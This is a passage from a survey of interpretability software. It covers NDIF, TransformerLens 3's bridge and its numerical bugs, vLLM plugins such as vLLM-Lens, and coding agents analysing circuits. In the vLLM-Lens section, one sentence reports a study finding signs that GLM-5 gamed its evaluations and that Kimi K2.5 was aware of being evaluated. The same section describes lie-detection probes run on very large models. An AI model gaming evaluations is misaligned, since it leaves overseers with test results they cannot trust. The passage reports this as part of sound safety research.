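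Access to NDIF is free. According to its document *The Fabric*, NDIF uses GPUs on Delta, a supercomputer at the Illinois centre, and the publicly funded machines are open only to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. The team tested the service with a pilot programme on the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Users can call `ndif_status()` in nnsight to see which models are available.

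People who don't want to write code can use Workbench, a website that runs common experiments on NDIF's models. NDIF (2025) announced the site's public beta that October.

For independent researchers, the rule about affiliation matters more than the price. A student at an American university can use NDIF to study a model that the university could not host itself, but a self-taught researcher in another country needs an American collaborator to use the service and can otherwise only run nnsight locally. The server software is also public, so another institution with enough GPUs could set up its own service.

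NDIF doesn't host closed models like GPT-4 or Claude, because it would need their weights. The team encourages the companies behind these models to offer the same kind of access themselves, which it suggests they could do without revealing the weights.

### How fast the libraries are

The developers of nnsight compared its speed with that of baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens. They patched activations for 32 prompts from the indirect object identification task on a machine with four H100 GPUs, and measured loading the model separately. These are some of the results, in seconds:

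| Library | Load GPT-2 XL | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, all four libraries patch at almost the same speed, because running the model takes up nearly all the time. TransformerLens takes about 15 seconds longer than the others to load the model, which the developers attribute to converting the weights. They say the libraries perform similarly except in loading, but TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL.

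The extra loading time is annoying for anyone who often restarts a notebook, but matters little in a long experiment. Patching each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads separately would take nearly six minutes at these speeds with any of the libraries. The developers conclude that researchers with their own GPUs should choose a library by its features and ease of use.

These figures also predate the new design. According to the December 2025 notes for version 0.5.13, nnsight had become faster, mainly for experiments with many interventions. The notes also describe settings that increase speed further by turning off features such as sharing variables between prompts.

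### When running remotely saves time

For the comparison with NDIF, the developers used OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta in many sizes. "Local" here means a cluster machine that the researcher controls. Times are again in seconds:

| Parameters | Load, local | Set up, NDIF | Patch, local | Patch, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
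| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

The paper "NNsight and NDIF" reports that NDIF saves time for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. The saving comes entirely from not having to load the model. The patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size tested, because the request has to travel to the server and back.

The time a researcher saves with NDIF therefore depends on the number of runs. With the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF is about 23 seconds faster to start than the local machine, but each patch takes 0.85 seconds longer. After 27 patches sent one at a time, the initial saving is gone. Grouping runs in a session should reduce the extra time, while a busy queue would increase it.

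This comparison assumes that the researcher has a machine that can hold the model. The benchmark doesn't measure the benefit to researchers without one, who can run a slightly slower experiment instead of none.

Petals, an earlier project, also lets people use models that are too large for their own machines. Volunteers each host some of a model's layers, and a user's request passes from one computer to the next. To change an activation, the user has to receive it, edit it locally and send it back. For a batch of 32 prompts of 17 tokens, with 8,192 numbers in the residual stream for each token, one layer's activations come to about 9 megabytes. Sending them takes 0.15 seconds in each direction over the developers' connection of 60 megabytes per second. NDIF makes the change on the server and returns only the final measurement.

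NDIF's developers installed private copies of Petals and NDIF on a server with one GPU. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, and NDIF was much faster at patching. That difference follows from the systems' designs, so it would probably hold elsewhere too. However, NDIF's own developers designed the test, and it did not measure how Petals performs with volunteers around the world or how NDIF performs with a long queue.

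## Numerical errors, upkeep and the redesign of TransformerLens (2024–2026)

TransformerLens runs its own reimplementation of a model, while nnsight runs the original code. A reimplementation may produce slightly different results from the original, and the original code may change whenever Hugging Face updates its Transformers library. Either problem can spoil an experiment without producing an error message. In April 2026, TransformerLens' maintainers introduced a version that wraps the original models, partly to avoid mismatches and partly because each reimplementation took so much work.

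### Why a copied model gives different numbers

After a month as maintainer in spring 2024, Meyer described two main problems with new models. Many people didn't know how to add one, and it was hard to ensure that its logits matched Hugging Face's.

Some of the mismatch is deliberate. Weight processing changes the raw logits and activations but should leave the probabilities alone. A fair test therefore compares the logarithms of the probabilities, with both models in 32-bit precision:

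```python
original = hf_model(tokens).logits.log_softmax(dim=-1)
copy = hooked_model(tokens).log_softmax(dim=-1)
print((original - copy).abs().max())
```

`log_softmax` cancels any constant added to every logit. A remaining difference of a few millionths is probably rounding, but a difference of a few hundredths probably means the copy contains a bug.

Computers store only a limited number of digits, so they round results, and the order of operations matters. In the common 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, and adding another 1 gives 2048 again, but adding the two ones first gives 2050. A copy that performs the same additions in a different order will therefore drift slightly from the original. Weight processing adds some more rounding, because the library stores each rewritten weight in the same limited number of digits.

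These errors usually stay small, but a mixture-of-experts model can amplify them. Mixtral, an open-weight model of this type, has eight MLPs, called experts, in each layer and a router that sends each token to the two with the highest scores. Suppose the second- and third-ranked experts score 1.250 and 1.249. An error of 0.002 can reverse their order and send the token through a different MLP, which produces a different output. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for Mixtral in half precision, the absolute error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

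An error of 0.002 changes the odds between two tokens by 0.2 per cent and is negligible beside the logit difference of 4.276 in the names notebook. But a standard deviation can hide a few much larger errors, and a switch of expert is the sort of rare event that would cause them. The maintainers suggest skipping weight processing or using a more precise number format.

Higher numerical precision doesn't reduce errors caused by bugs. Several bugs in TransformerLens 2 involved the way Llama models represent positions. Llama rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the position, whereas GPT-2 adds a position vector. A constant called the base sets how fast each pair turns. In a head with 128 dimensions, the middle pair turns by $1/\sqrt{\text{base}}$ radians per token. Over 100 tokens this comes to 1 radian if the base is 10,000 and only 0.14 if it is 500,000.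 Code with the wrong base runs without an error because the tensors still have the right shape and the attention weights still sum to one.

According to TransformerLens' release notes, version 2.8.1 corrected the rotation base for the Llama 3.1 models and included a tool for comparing logits. Version 2.9.0 fixed a bug that made Bloom models produce "weird outputs" when they reused stored keys and values. The notes for version 2.15.1 list another fix to Llama's rotations. The release notes don't give the size of these errors, so researchers who had already used the models would have to rerun their experiments to find out whether the results changed.

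Testing was also difficult because the project ran automatic tests on the smallest model in each family, and even the smallest Llama had seven billion parameters. Meyer proposed testing a tiny version with random weights instead, which would check the code for consistency but not the behaviour of the full model.

### How an update broke experiments silently

Researchers who run the original code avoid errors made in copying it, but they depend on details that Hugging Face may change. The best-documented case is the change in Transformers 4.54 described earlier, when Llama and Qwen layers stopped wrapping their output in a tuple. The following code reproduces the resulting mistake without loading a model. The function is meant to erase the residual stream at the last token of every prompt.

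```python
import torch

def erase_last_token(output):
    resid = output[0]     # meant to take the tensor out of the tuple
    resid[:, -1] = 0      # meant as: every prompt, last token

old = (torch.ones(8, 14, 4096),)   # layer output before 4.54
new = torch.ones(8, 14, 4096)      # layer output from 4.54 on

erase_last_token(old)
erase_last_token(new)
print((old[0] == 0).sum().item())  # 32768
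print((new == 0).sum().item())     # 14
```

The batch has eight prompts of 14 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token. With the old format, the function erases 8 × 4,096 numbers, as intended. With the new format, `output[0]` is only the first prompt, a 14 × 4,096 grid. The expression `[:, -1]` then selects the last of the 4,096 numbers at each token, so the function changes only 14 numbers, all in the first prompt. Both lines are valid Python with either format. The researcher would see almost no effect and might conclude that the layer doesn't matter.

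Whether Python raises an error depends on small coding choices. If the function had rebuilt the tuple with `(resid,) + output[1:]`, Python would have raised one, because it can't join a tuple to a tensor.

The release notes in Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* (2025) list six breaking changes, but not the new return type. The notes also describe work to shorten the model code and move the handling of optional outputs, such as attention patterns, out of it, which is probably where the new return type came from. For most users it was an internal detail, since the complete model still returned the same kind of result.

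A change that causes an error is easier to deal with. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0* (2026) warns that attention code calling `self.rotary_fn` will break and must call the function directly instead. Anyone who misses the warning gets an error that names the missing function.

An update can also change the model's numerical outputs. The Hugging Face forum discussion *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions* describes GPT-2 giving different results under different versions of the library. One suggested fix restores the attention-mask code from version 4.50.0, though the person who posted it had not confirmed that it worked. A claim that a model matches Hugging Face is therefore of little use unless the researcher also records the library version.

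Changes like the one in 4.54 mostly did not affect TransformerLens 2, because it took only the weights from Hugging Face and used them in its own layers.

### nnterp's common names and load-time tests

Dumas published nnterp in November 2025 to give nnsight users some of the same protection while keeping the original code. Its `StandardizedTransformer` class loads a model through nnsight and renames the modules, so every model's layers are under `layers` and GPT-2's `attn` becomes `self_attn`. The original names still work.

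nnterp also provides accessors, because renaming alone wouldn't have prevented the tuple bug. `model.layers_output[5]` always reads or sets the activation tensor of layer 5, whether the module returns a tensor or a tuple. If nnterp doesn't recognize a model's module names, the user can supply the mapping in a small configuration.

When a model loads, nnterp checks four things:

1. The modules' outputs have the expected shapes.
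2. Attention probabilities sum to 1.
3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality.

Dumas reports that the tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day. They run on the user's installation, so they can detect an incompatible update released after nnterp. The second check would also catch the mistake in the nnsight guide described earlier, where an example saves the heads' output as `attn_weights`, because that output doesn't sum to 1.

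They are still only sanity checks, as Dumas acknowledges. Some models normalise an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The values before and after normalisation have the same shape, and changing either one changes the model's answer, so code that exposes the wrong one could pass the checks.

Access to attention probabilities is the most fragile part of nnterp. It relies on finding a particular variable inside Hugging Face's code, and can break if a new release renames that variable. Four of the 26 model classes that Dumas lists as tested did not yet support it. At publication, nnterp also lacked standard access to queries, keys, values and individual MLP neurons, so TransformerLens remained more convenient for studying the parts of a head, at least in the models it could load. Dumas was at that point still exploring how to run nnterp on NDIF.

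### TransformerBridge

Users of TransformerLens complained most often about missing models. In 2024, Meyer listed a general wrapper for Hugging Face models as one possible solution, though he doubted that any of the ideas under discussion would be the final one. TransformerLens 3.0, which Jonah Larson announced on 17 April 2026, includes such a wrapper.

Its central class, `TransformerBridge`, loads the Hugging Face model and keeps its code. An architecture adapter identifies which of the model's modules are the embedding, layers, attention, MLPs and normalisation, and the bridge puts hook points with common names on them. To support a new model family, a contributor writes an adapter instead of a new implementation. The methods researchers use most, `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks`, work as before.

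Larson says the library covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. The 9,000 figure includes thousands of modified versions that nobody has tested individually, because one adapter covers every model on Hugging Face with the same architecture. During the beta phase, when the total was almost 5,000, Meyer called this "hypothetical support". The project publishes a table showing which models it has verified.

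The bridge also dropped the old loader's parameters for splitting a model across several GPUs, loading only its first few layers and setting a different context length. Larson asked anyone who needed them to describe their use. Losing the GPU option was awkward for a release meant to support newer models, many of which don't fit on one GPU. The main hook names also changed. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` became `blocks.0.hook_in`, although the old name still works.

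Existing code can keep using `HookedTransformer` throughout version 3. The maintainers plan to remove that class in the next major version and may also remove the old hook names. Much of the teaching material from 2023 uses both, so instructors will eventually have to revise it or tell learners to install an older version.

### Running an old notebook without compatibility mode

The riskiest change for existing users is that the bridge no longer processes the weights by default. To get the old treatment, the user has to add a line, as TransformerLens' migration guide explains:

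```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

Without the last line, the script usually still runs, and many of its results are correct. In the names notebook, the attention patterns, the logit differences of 4.276 and −2.738, and the recovery scores from patching heads should stay the same apart from rounding, because none of them depends on how the library stores the weights.

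Other results change. The raw logit for "John" shifts by the constant that the processing previously subtracted. The separate output bias that favoured "John" over "Mary" by 1.3 disappears, because that effect is now inside the last LayerNorm. Zeroing a head may also have a different effect, because the head's output includes its value bias again.

Direct logit attribution can give badly wrong results. The earlier LayerNorm example had a residual stream of $(4, 1, 1)$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. Its single output now represents the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Suppose an attention head wrote $(4, 1, 0)$ to the stream and an MLP wrote $(0, 0, 1)$. The notebook divides each component's contribution by $\sqrt{2}$ and multiplies the result by the model's output weights.

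With processing, those weights are $(-2, 0, 2)$ and there is a bias of 3. Without it, they are $(1, 4, 2)$ and there is no bias, because the scaling and shifting that belong to LayerNorm are no longer part of them. The same code then gives:

| | With compatibility mode | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head | −5.66 | 5.66 |
| MLP | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Output bias | 3.00 | 0 |
| Sum | −1.24 | 7.07 |
| Model's actual output | −1.24 | −1.24 |

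The head appears to favour "John" when it actually favours "Mary". These numbers are exaggerated for illustration, but a simple test for the problem is to check whether the contributions and the bias add up to the model's actual logit difference. If they don't, the notebook is using the wrong weights or has left out part of the calculation.

Raw weights are still a sensible default. Activations now match Hugging Face's, and models whose computation centring would change, such as those with RMSNorm, load without special treatment. But people who move working code to the new class can go wrong if they assume that similar method names mean identical numbers.

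### Bugs in the new version

According to the package tracker depscope, version 3.1.0 was on Python's package index by early May 2026. *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a September 2026 copy of the TransformerLens repository, puts coverage at more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families. By then the maintainers had added and tested multi-GPU loading for the bridge. Many of the new adapters list Claude, an AI model, as a co-author.

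The notes on these changes show that wrapping didn't eliminate copying errors. To place hook points inside attention, many adapters still recompute attention with the bridge's own code. One such routine read a setting for rotary embeddings but never applied it, which caused an error of about 0.005 in the attention output on a small test version of GLM-4.7-Flash. When an architecture doesn't fit the bridge's attention code, the adapter leaves the whole calculation to the original code. The results can then match exactly, as they did for RWKV, a language model that replaces attention with a recurrent calculation. However, users can access fewer intermediate values this way.

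Compatibility mode also had bugs. It crashed on GLM models. On StarCoder2, a model for writing code, it ran but gave some biases the wrong shape, and log probabilities were off by 0.0322, enough to change a token's probability by about 3 per cent. The maintainers' automated test run had missed both bugs because it skipped comparisons with `HookedTransformer`, the only tests that turned compatibility mode on. After the repair, the StarCoder2 difference fell to less than a millionth.

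The numerical error was worse in VaultGemma, where turning on compatibility mode shifted the logits by 9.6 even with every processing step disabled and no stored weight changed. The developers recorded the fault to work on later and excluded the model from that part of the tests.

| Model | Cause | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, half precision | Rounding, amplified by the choice of experts | 0.002, standard deviation of logit error |
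| GLM-4.7-Flash, small test version | Ignored rotary setting | 0.005, largest difference in attention output |
| StarCoder2, compatibility mode | Biases in the wrong shape | 0.0322, log probability |
| VaultGemma, compatibility mode | Unresolved fault in the bridge | 9.6, logits |

The figures in the table measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale. They do suggest that bugs are a bigger risk to researchers than rounding errors.

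The project's tests compare each adapter with the original model and check its hooks, its cache and the text it generates. That is a clear improvement on 2024, when Meyer was still planning a tool to compare logits. But many recent models are too large to run in 32-bit precision on the developers' own machines. For several model families, they tested a tiny model with random weights, much as Meyer had proposed, and listed the real models as unverified.

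Because the bridge matches the original model exactly, it also reproduces the original's faults. The published code for GIDD, a language model that generates text by gradually removing noise, sometimes returned invalid numbers on a CPU, and the bridge returned the same ones. The bridge also now has to keep up with changes to Hugging Face's Transformers library. Transformers 5 changed where models store their rotary settings and the shape of some routers' scores, and a later release in that series required new layer names for Mamba, another architecture without attention. TransformerLens' maintainers now deal with the kind of breakage that nnsight's users already faced, though when they repair an adapter, they fix the problem for everyone.

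### Who maintains TransformerLens, and who pays

Small teams have done this work with short-term funding. At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Meyer to take over, and Meyer started part-time in early April. He had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer and was not a researcher. In his first month he merged about 30 proposed changes from around 20 people, many of which had been waiting for some time. He hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year.

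In 2025 he asked for money on Manifund to finish the bridge, which already existed as a proof of concept. He requested $10,000 to pay himself for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. With the full goal of $30,000, he could manage the library for the rest of the year.

Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and funded the two months. He disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his own projects would benefit from the new version, but said he had no financial stake in it. The conflict of interest seems mild, since the software is free for everyone. Still, the library's creator himself had to fund a redesign that many other groups wanted. In a comment supporting the request, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the package, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

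The sums were small compared with the grants to ARENA, whose interpretability exercises depend on the library. Funders may find a course with a list of graduates easier to judge than a repair that prevents unnoticed errors. The request did succeed, and Meyer later reported that the beta was out, that it covered about 90 per cent of uses and that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

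The bridge still took longer than two months. Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer elsewhere, began contributing in autumn 2025 and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Larson finished the release two months later with Meyer's help. In his announcement, he credited Meyer with much of the design and didn't say who, if anyone, was paying for the work by then. In June 2026, TransformerLens' project page listed both men as maintainers.

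## Serving engines and coding agents (2025–2026)

TransformerLens 3 and the standard version of nnsight run models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which generates text slowly. This hardly matters when patching a few hundred short prompts, but some newer methods need far more text. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the interpretability research company saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, or about 33 terabytes after compression, to study Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model. That job would take nearly a year of continuous running at 100 tokens per second, but less than two days at 20,000.

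Goodfire reached that kind of speed with serving engines, which are programs that run a model fast for many requests at once. Since 2025 several groups have connected interpretability tools to vLLM, one of the most widely used engines. Over the same period, researchers began giving some of their programming to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, which raises the question of what work a library still saves its users.

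### Why vLLM is hard to hook

vLLM doesn't wait for one batch of prompts to finish before it starts the next. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, explains that after each step the engine considers new requests alongside those already in progress. It also lays the tokens of all these requests end to end in one long list. Ordinary Transformers code keeps them in a grid, with one row of tokens for each prompt.

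Suppose request A is a new prompt of 14 tokens, while B and C are partway through their answers and need one token each. C then finishes, and a new prompt of nine tokens, D, arrives. The residual stream might have this layout:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | rows 0–13 | row 14 | row 15 | |
| Next step | row 0 | row 1 | | rows 2–10 |

A hook written for the grid can easily select the wrong values here. In the grid, `resid[:, -1]` selects the last token of every prompt. In vLLM's list, it selects the last of the several thousand numbers in every row, across all requests. `resid[-1]` selects one token, but that token belongs to C in the first step and to D in the next.

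vLLM also splits large models over several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's matrices. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers, so layer 5 and layer 50 may be on separate machines. Engineers often combine the two. According to vLLM, tensor parallelism can extend across machines if the connections between them are fast. A researcher who wants one activation therefore has to know which GPU computes it and whether that GPU has all of it.

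Memory is another obstacle. In a post about glassbox, a plugin that extracts summary signals from attention, vLLM (2026) points out that raw activations and full attention matrices take up a lot of memory. GPU memory that holds them can't be used to serve requests.

### How vLLM-Lens keeps requests apart

*vLLM-lens* (Cooney, 2026) describes a plugin that does this bookkeeping for the user. The UK government's AI Security Institute published it on GitHub in April 2026. The user sends an ordinary request with the numbers of the layers whose activations should be saved, or with a steering vector, which the plugin adds to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. The plugin then attaches PyTorch hooks inside vLLM's worker processes, of which there is usually one per GPU.

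At each step, the hook looks up two things that vLLM already records, namely where each request's rows begin and which request they belong to. This simplified code applies a steering vector to request B in the first step of the example:

```python
starts = [0, 14, 15, 16]      # first row of A, B and C, then the end
requests = ["A", "B", "C"]
steering = {"B": vector}      # only B asked for steering

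for i, request in enumerate(requests):
    if request in steering:
        resid[starts[i]:starts[i + 1]] += steering[request]
```

The vLLM plugin saves activations by the same method, moves them to ordinary memory and compresses them without loss. vLLM often computes a few more tokens than it needs, so the plugin trims the extra activations before returning the rest with the answer.

Tensor parallelism is manageable for the residual stream because the GPUs add up their partial results after each attention or MLP block, leaving each with the same complete copy. The plugin saves the copy from one GPU but has to apply steering on all of them to keep the copies identical.

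Since each request carries its own instructions, one batch can include steered requests, requests whose activations are saved and ordinary conversations. This helps researchers who are auditing a model and want to question it and read its activations together. Previously, they often generated the answers with vLLM, then loaded the model again in Transformers to examine its activations.

### Up to 45 times faster

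The vLLM-Lens developers measured the time needed to generate 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, one of Meta's older open-weight models, on a single GPU. The prompts came from the Alpaca dataset, and each tool had to save one layer of the residual stream at every token. vLLM-Lens was

- 8.1 times faster than Transformers with ordinary hooks,
- 10.6 times faster than nnsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM,
- 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens.

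It was about 20 per cent slower than vLLM with no activations saved.

These ratios also mean that nnsight on vLLM took about 1.3 times as long as plain Transformers. The code that extracts activations can therefore use up all the time a fast engine saves. The result is very different from the nnsight team's 2025 benchmark, in which the libraries patched an eight-billion-parameter model at almost the same speed. That benchmark used a fixed batch of short prompts, while this test generated 1,000 answers, which gives vLLM's scheduling much more opportunity to help.

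To try to make the comparison fair, the developers followed the other tools' available documentation and, for those based on Transformers, started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the size until the run fitted in memory. But they ran the test on Isambard, the British computing cluster they had used to optimise vLLM-Lens, and they acknowledge that this may favour their plugin. The task also suits a tool built to save the residual stream during generation, so the result is no reason to expect a 45-fold gain when patching attention heads in GPT-2 small.

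The speed gap with nnsight was probably temporary, since the developers attribute most of it to problems that a pending change to nnsight addressed. In a provisional test of that change, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was still 1.9 times slower on four.

nnsight had supported vLLM for some time by then. NDIF announced the feature with version 0.4 in February 2025, and NDIF rebuilt it that December to work with tensor parallelism. The documentation for version 0.8.4 from NDIF still includes vLLM, but gives no speed figures. The claim that nnsight has caught up on one GPU therefore depends on a competitor's provisional test of unreleased code. Nobody should repeat the 10.6 figure as a description of current nnsight, or assume that the four-GPU gap has closed.

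### Probing a trillion-parameter model

Some behaviour may appear only in very large models. The developers cite a 2026 study by Read and colleagues, who found signs that GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 was aware of being evaluated, but did not find the same in smaller models. To test vLLM-Lens at this scale, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on a set of 371 role-playing samples. They used machines with four H100 GPUs each:

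| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

The run on Kimi K2.5 took just over twice as long as the one on Gemma 3 and used eight times as many GPUs, so it required 18 times as much GPU time. A researcher with access to a cluster could now probe a trillion-parameter model in a few minutes. Somebody without 16 H100s would still need to rent them or use a shared service such as NDIF.

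The developers could not run a comparison with nnsight across several machines because nnsight ran out of memory in their tests with more than about 100 samples, even on small models, and did not yet support pipeline parallelism.

In exchange for this speed, vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream. It suits what its developers call top-down techniques, which locate or alter information without fully explaining how the model processes it. These include probes, steering and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. vLLM-Lens doesn't expose individual heads, so a researcher can't use it to patch the name movers one at a time. Cooney directs people who need more flexibility to nnsight or TransformerLens.

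### Other tools on vLLM

vLLM can now save the residual stream at chosen layers without a plugin. As Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* explains, this feature reuses the engine's code for speculative decoding, a way of speeding up generation in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to check. The developers of IBM's *vLLM Hook* object that it requires loading a small drafting model, which leaves less room for the keys and values of ongoing requests. Both groups offer rival tools that reach more of the model, and IBM's can track attention as well as steer.

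In August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, the software behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features (*Introducing*, Lin 2026). It runs on vLLM by default and offers 34 hook points with the same names across architectures. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but in a demonstration of one analysis on the same model, interp-engine was about seven times faster. Throughput measures tokens processed per second, which may not predict how long one researcher waits for a result.

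Lin also compared the outputs for more than 50 models with those of Transformers and other interpretability tools, and published the scripts so users can repeat the tests. The comparisons exposed incorrect outputs in several other engines, and he helped fix them. An engine can evidently provide access to more than the residual stream at high speed, but each extra hook point is another place where it can return the wrong values.

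### What coding agents now do

vLLM-Lens was released without an interface for custom hooks, though its developers were working on one in the style of Garcon. In version 1.1.0, users who need a custom hook have to edit the source code, which Cooney expects coding agents to do easily enough. The developers report some success with this, but they also found that agents struggle to understand vLLM's internals, partly because its plugin system is poorly documented, so they wrote an explanation of how their plugin works. Agents apparently find it much easier to add a hook next to an existing one than to work out where the first one belongs.

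For TransformerLens 3, Larson was developing a tool that uses Claude to draft an architecture adapter from a model's description on Hugging Face. The project presents it as a first step towards possibly automating adapter writing altogether. Contributors start from the draft, then run the same verification suite as for any other adapter.

NDIF provides coding agents with instructions for using nnsight. Users of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can install them as a "skill", a package of guidance that the agent reads when needed, or give the agent the documentation directly. The instructions help because a language model was probably trained on several years of nnsight code, including syntax that no longer works or now means something else. NDIF's long guide for agents covers common mistakes and debugging, but even that can be out of date, since its opening example still treats the output of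 a GPT-2 layer as a tuple.

Lin built interp-engine with AI assistance that he describes as carefully directed and validated. He expects most people to use it through an agent, by naming the library in their request.

### Whether agents make libraries less necessary

If an agent can write a hook in a minute, a researcher has less reason to learn a library's interface. The agent can inspect the model, find the right module and check whether it returns a tuple. It can also write code for a new model before a library's maintainers add support, and include only what the experiment needs. A small library that agents can extend, such as vLLM-Lens, may then be more useful than a large one designed to cover every use.

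One reason to keep shared libraries is that so many mistakes in this work are silent. The tuple bug would have been just as silent if an agent had written the code, and agents produce code faster than people can read it. Each project that writes its own hooks also has to check them. When several hundred projects use one library, the first person to notice a wrong rotation setting can fix it for all of them.

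TransformerLens 3 has many adapters co-authored by Claude. Bugs got through where the automated tests skipped a comparison, but human contributors had made similar mistakes in version 2, so the tests seem to have mattered more than who wrote the code.

An agent can also write tests, but if it misunderstands what a module returns, it may build the same misunderstanding into the test. Comparing the result with an independent implementation avoids this, and maintainers have already done that work for the models they list as verified. Agents therefore weaken the case for using a library to save typing but strengthen the case for using one to check results, at least until agents can be trusted to notice silent errors themselves. No study has yet settled this by giving agents the same experiments with and without a library and counting the wrong answers.

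### MURANO's shorter scripts

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework built on nnterp and nnsight, and offers some evidence of how much code a higher-level library can remove. The user writes an experiment as a list of steps, such as recording activations, finding important heads and patching them. Each step declares the results it needs and produces. Components have standard addresses, so `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token.

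The team counted the logical statements in three experiments, leaving out imports, comments, printing and shared setup:

| Experiment | MURANO | Direct code |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every head on the names task | 17 | 35 (nnsight) |
| Add a "truth" direction to a model's activations | 10 | 14 (nnsight) |
| Find and steer a sparse autoencoder feature | 13 | 24 (SAELens) |

When a coding agent can write statements in seconds, saving 4 to 18 of them mainly helps the person who has to read the script and decide whether it is right. The team did not measure how long people took or how many errors they made, and did not test coding agents.

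Before each step runs, MURANO checks that the required results exist and match any declared types. This would stop an agent from patching heads before selecting them, but not from patching the wrong token, because that token's activation also has the right type. MURANO also doesn't check whether a step's result matches the output type declared for that step.

The reproductions show that researchers still have to interpret results carefully even when the software is correct. On the names task, MURANO recovered the three name movers and two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had reported. But patching queries through the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference for only two of the three name movers and slightly raised it for the third. Replacing all three name movers with their average outputs raised the logit difference slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, when one might have expected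 a large drop. Backup heads could explain this, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. An agent that reported only the recovered heads would have made the circuit look simpler than it is.

### An agent that chose its own experiments

Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could work out what each component in a circuit did. They gave it 20 prompts and a list of components already known to belong to the circuit. The agent didn't have to write any hook code, because it had four tools built with TransformerLens, which ran the logit lens, patched activations, returned attention patterns and listed token positions.

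In each round, the agent studied the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, often with its own prompts. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job. The team used six published circuits, ranging from eight heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in LLaMA-7B, and ran the component analysis three times for each. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, an average of 14.2 per component.

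For comparison, the team gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for an explanation in a single pass, with no follow-up experiments. It did about as well as the agent. Both often came close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently. Being able to run experiments easily, as TransformerLens lets people do, did not reliably lead this agent to better conclusions.

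Comparing the results with published work is also a problem, because Claude may have memorized that work. When the team asked Claude about the names circuit, it listed the classes of heads and their layer and head numbers without running anything. To test whether it was relying on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Claude's performance fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so it was using the evidence to some extent. With less noise, its performance hardly changed, which could mean either that it had memorized the answer or that it could still detect the pattern.

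The published answers weren't always right either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

They therefore tried a measure that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. A grouping scores higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, when it puts interchangeable heads together. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, the one-shot version's averaged −0.08 and random groups scored −0.28. On the LLaMA-7B circuit, though, the agent's groups averaged −0.13, below the one-shot version's −0.09 and the published groups' 0.17.

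Claude Opus 4.1 came out in 2025, and newer models may design better experiments. Their training data may also include more of the literature, so a convincing test would need unpublished circuits.

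## How much of the growth the libraries explain

Interpretability research has grown quickly since 2022, and use of the libraries has grown with it. That doesn't show the libraries caused the growth, because open-weight models, ChatGPT, new funding and several encouraging findings all arrived around the same time.

### Papers, submissions, applicants and downloads

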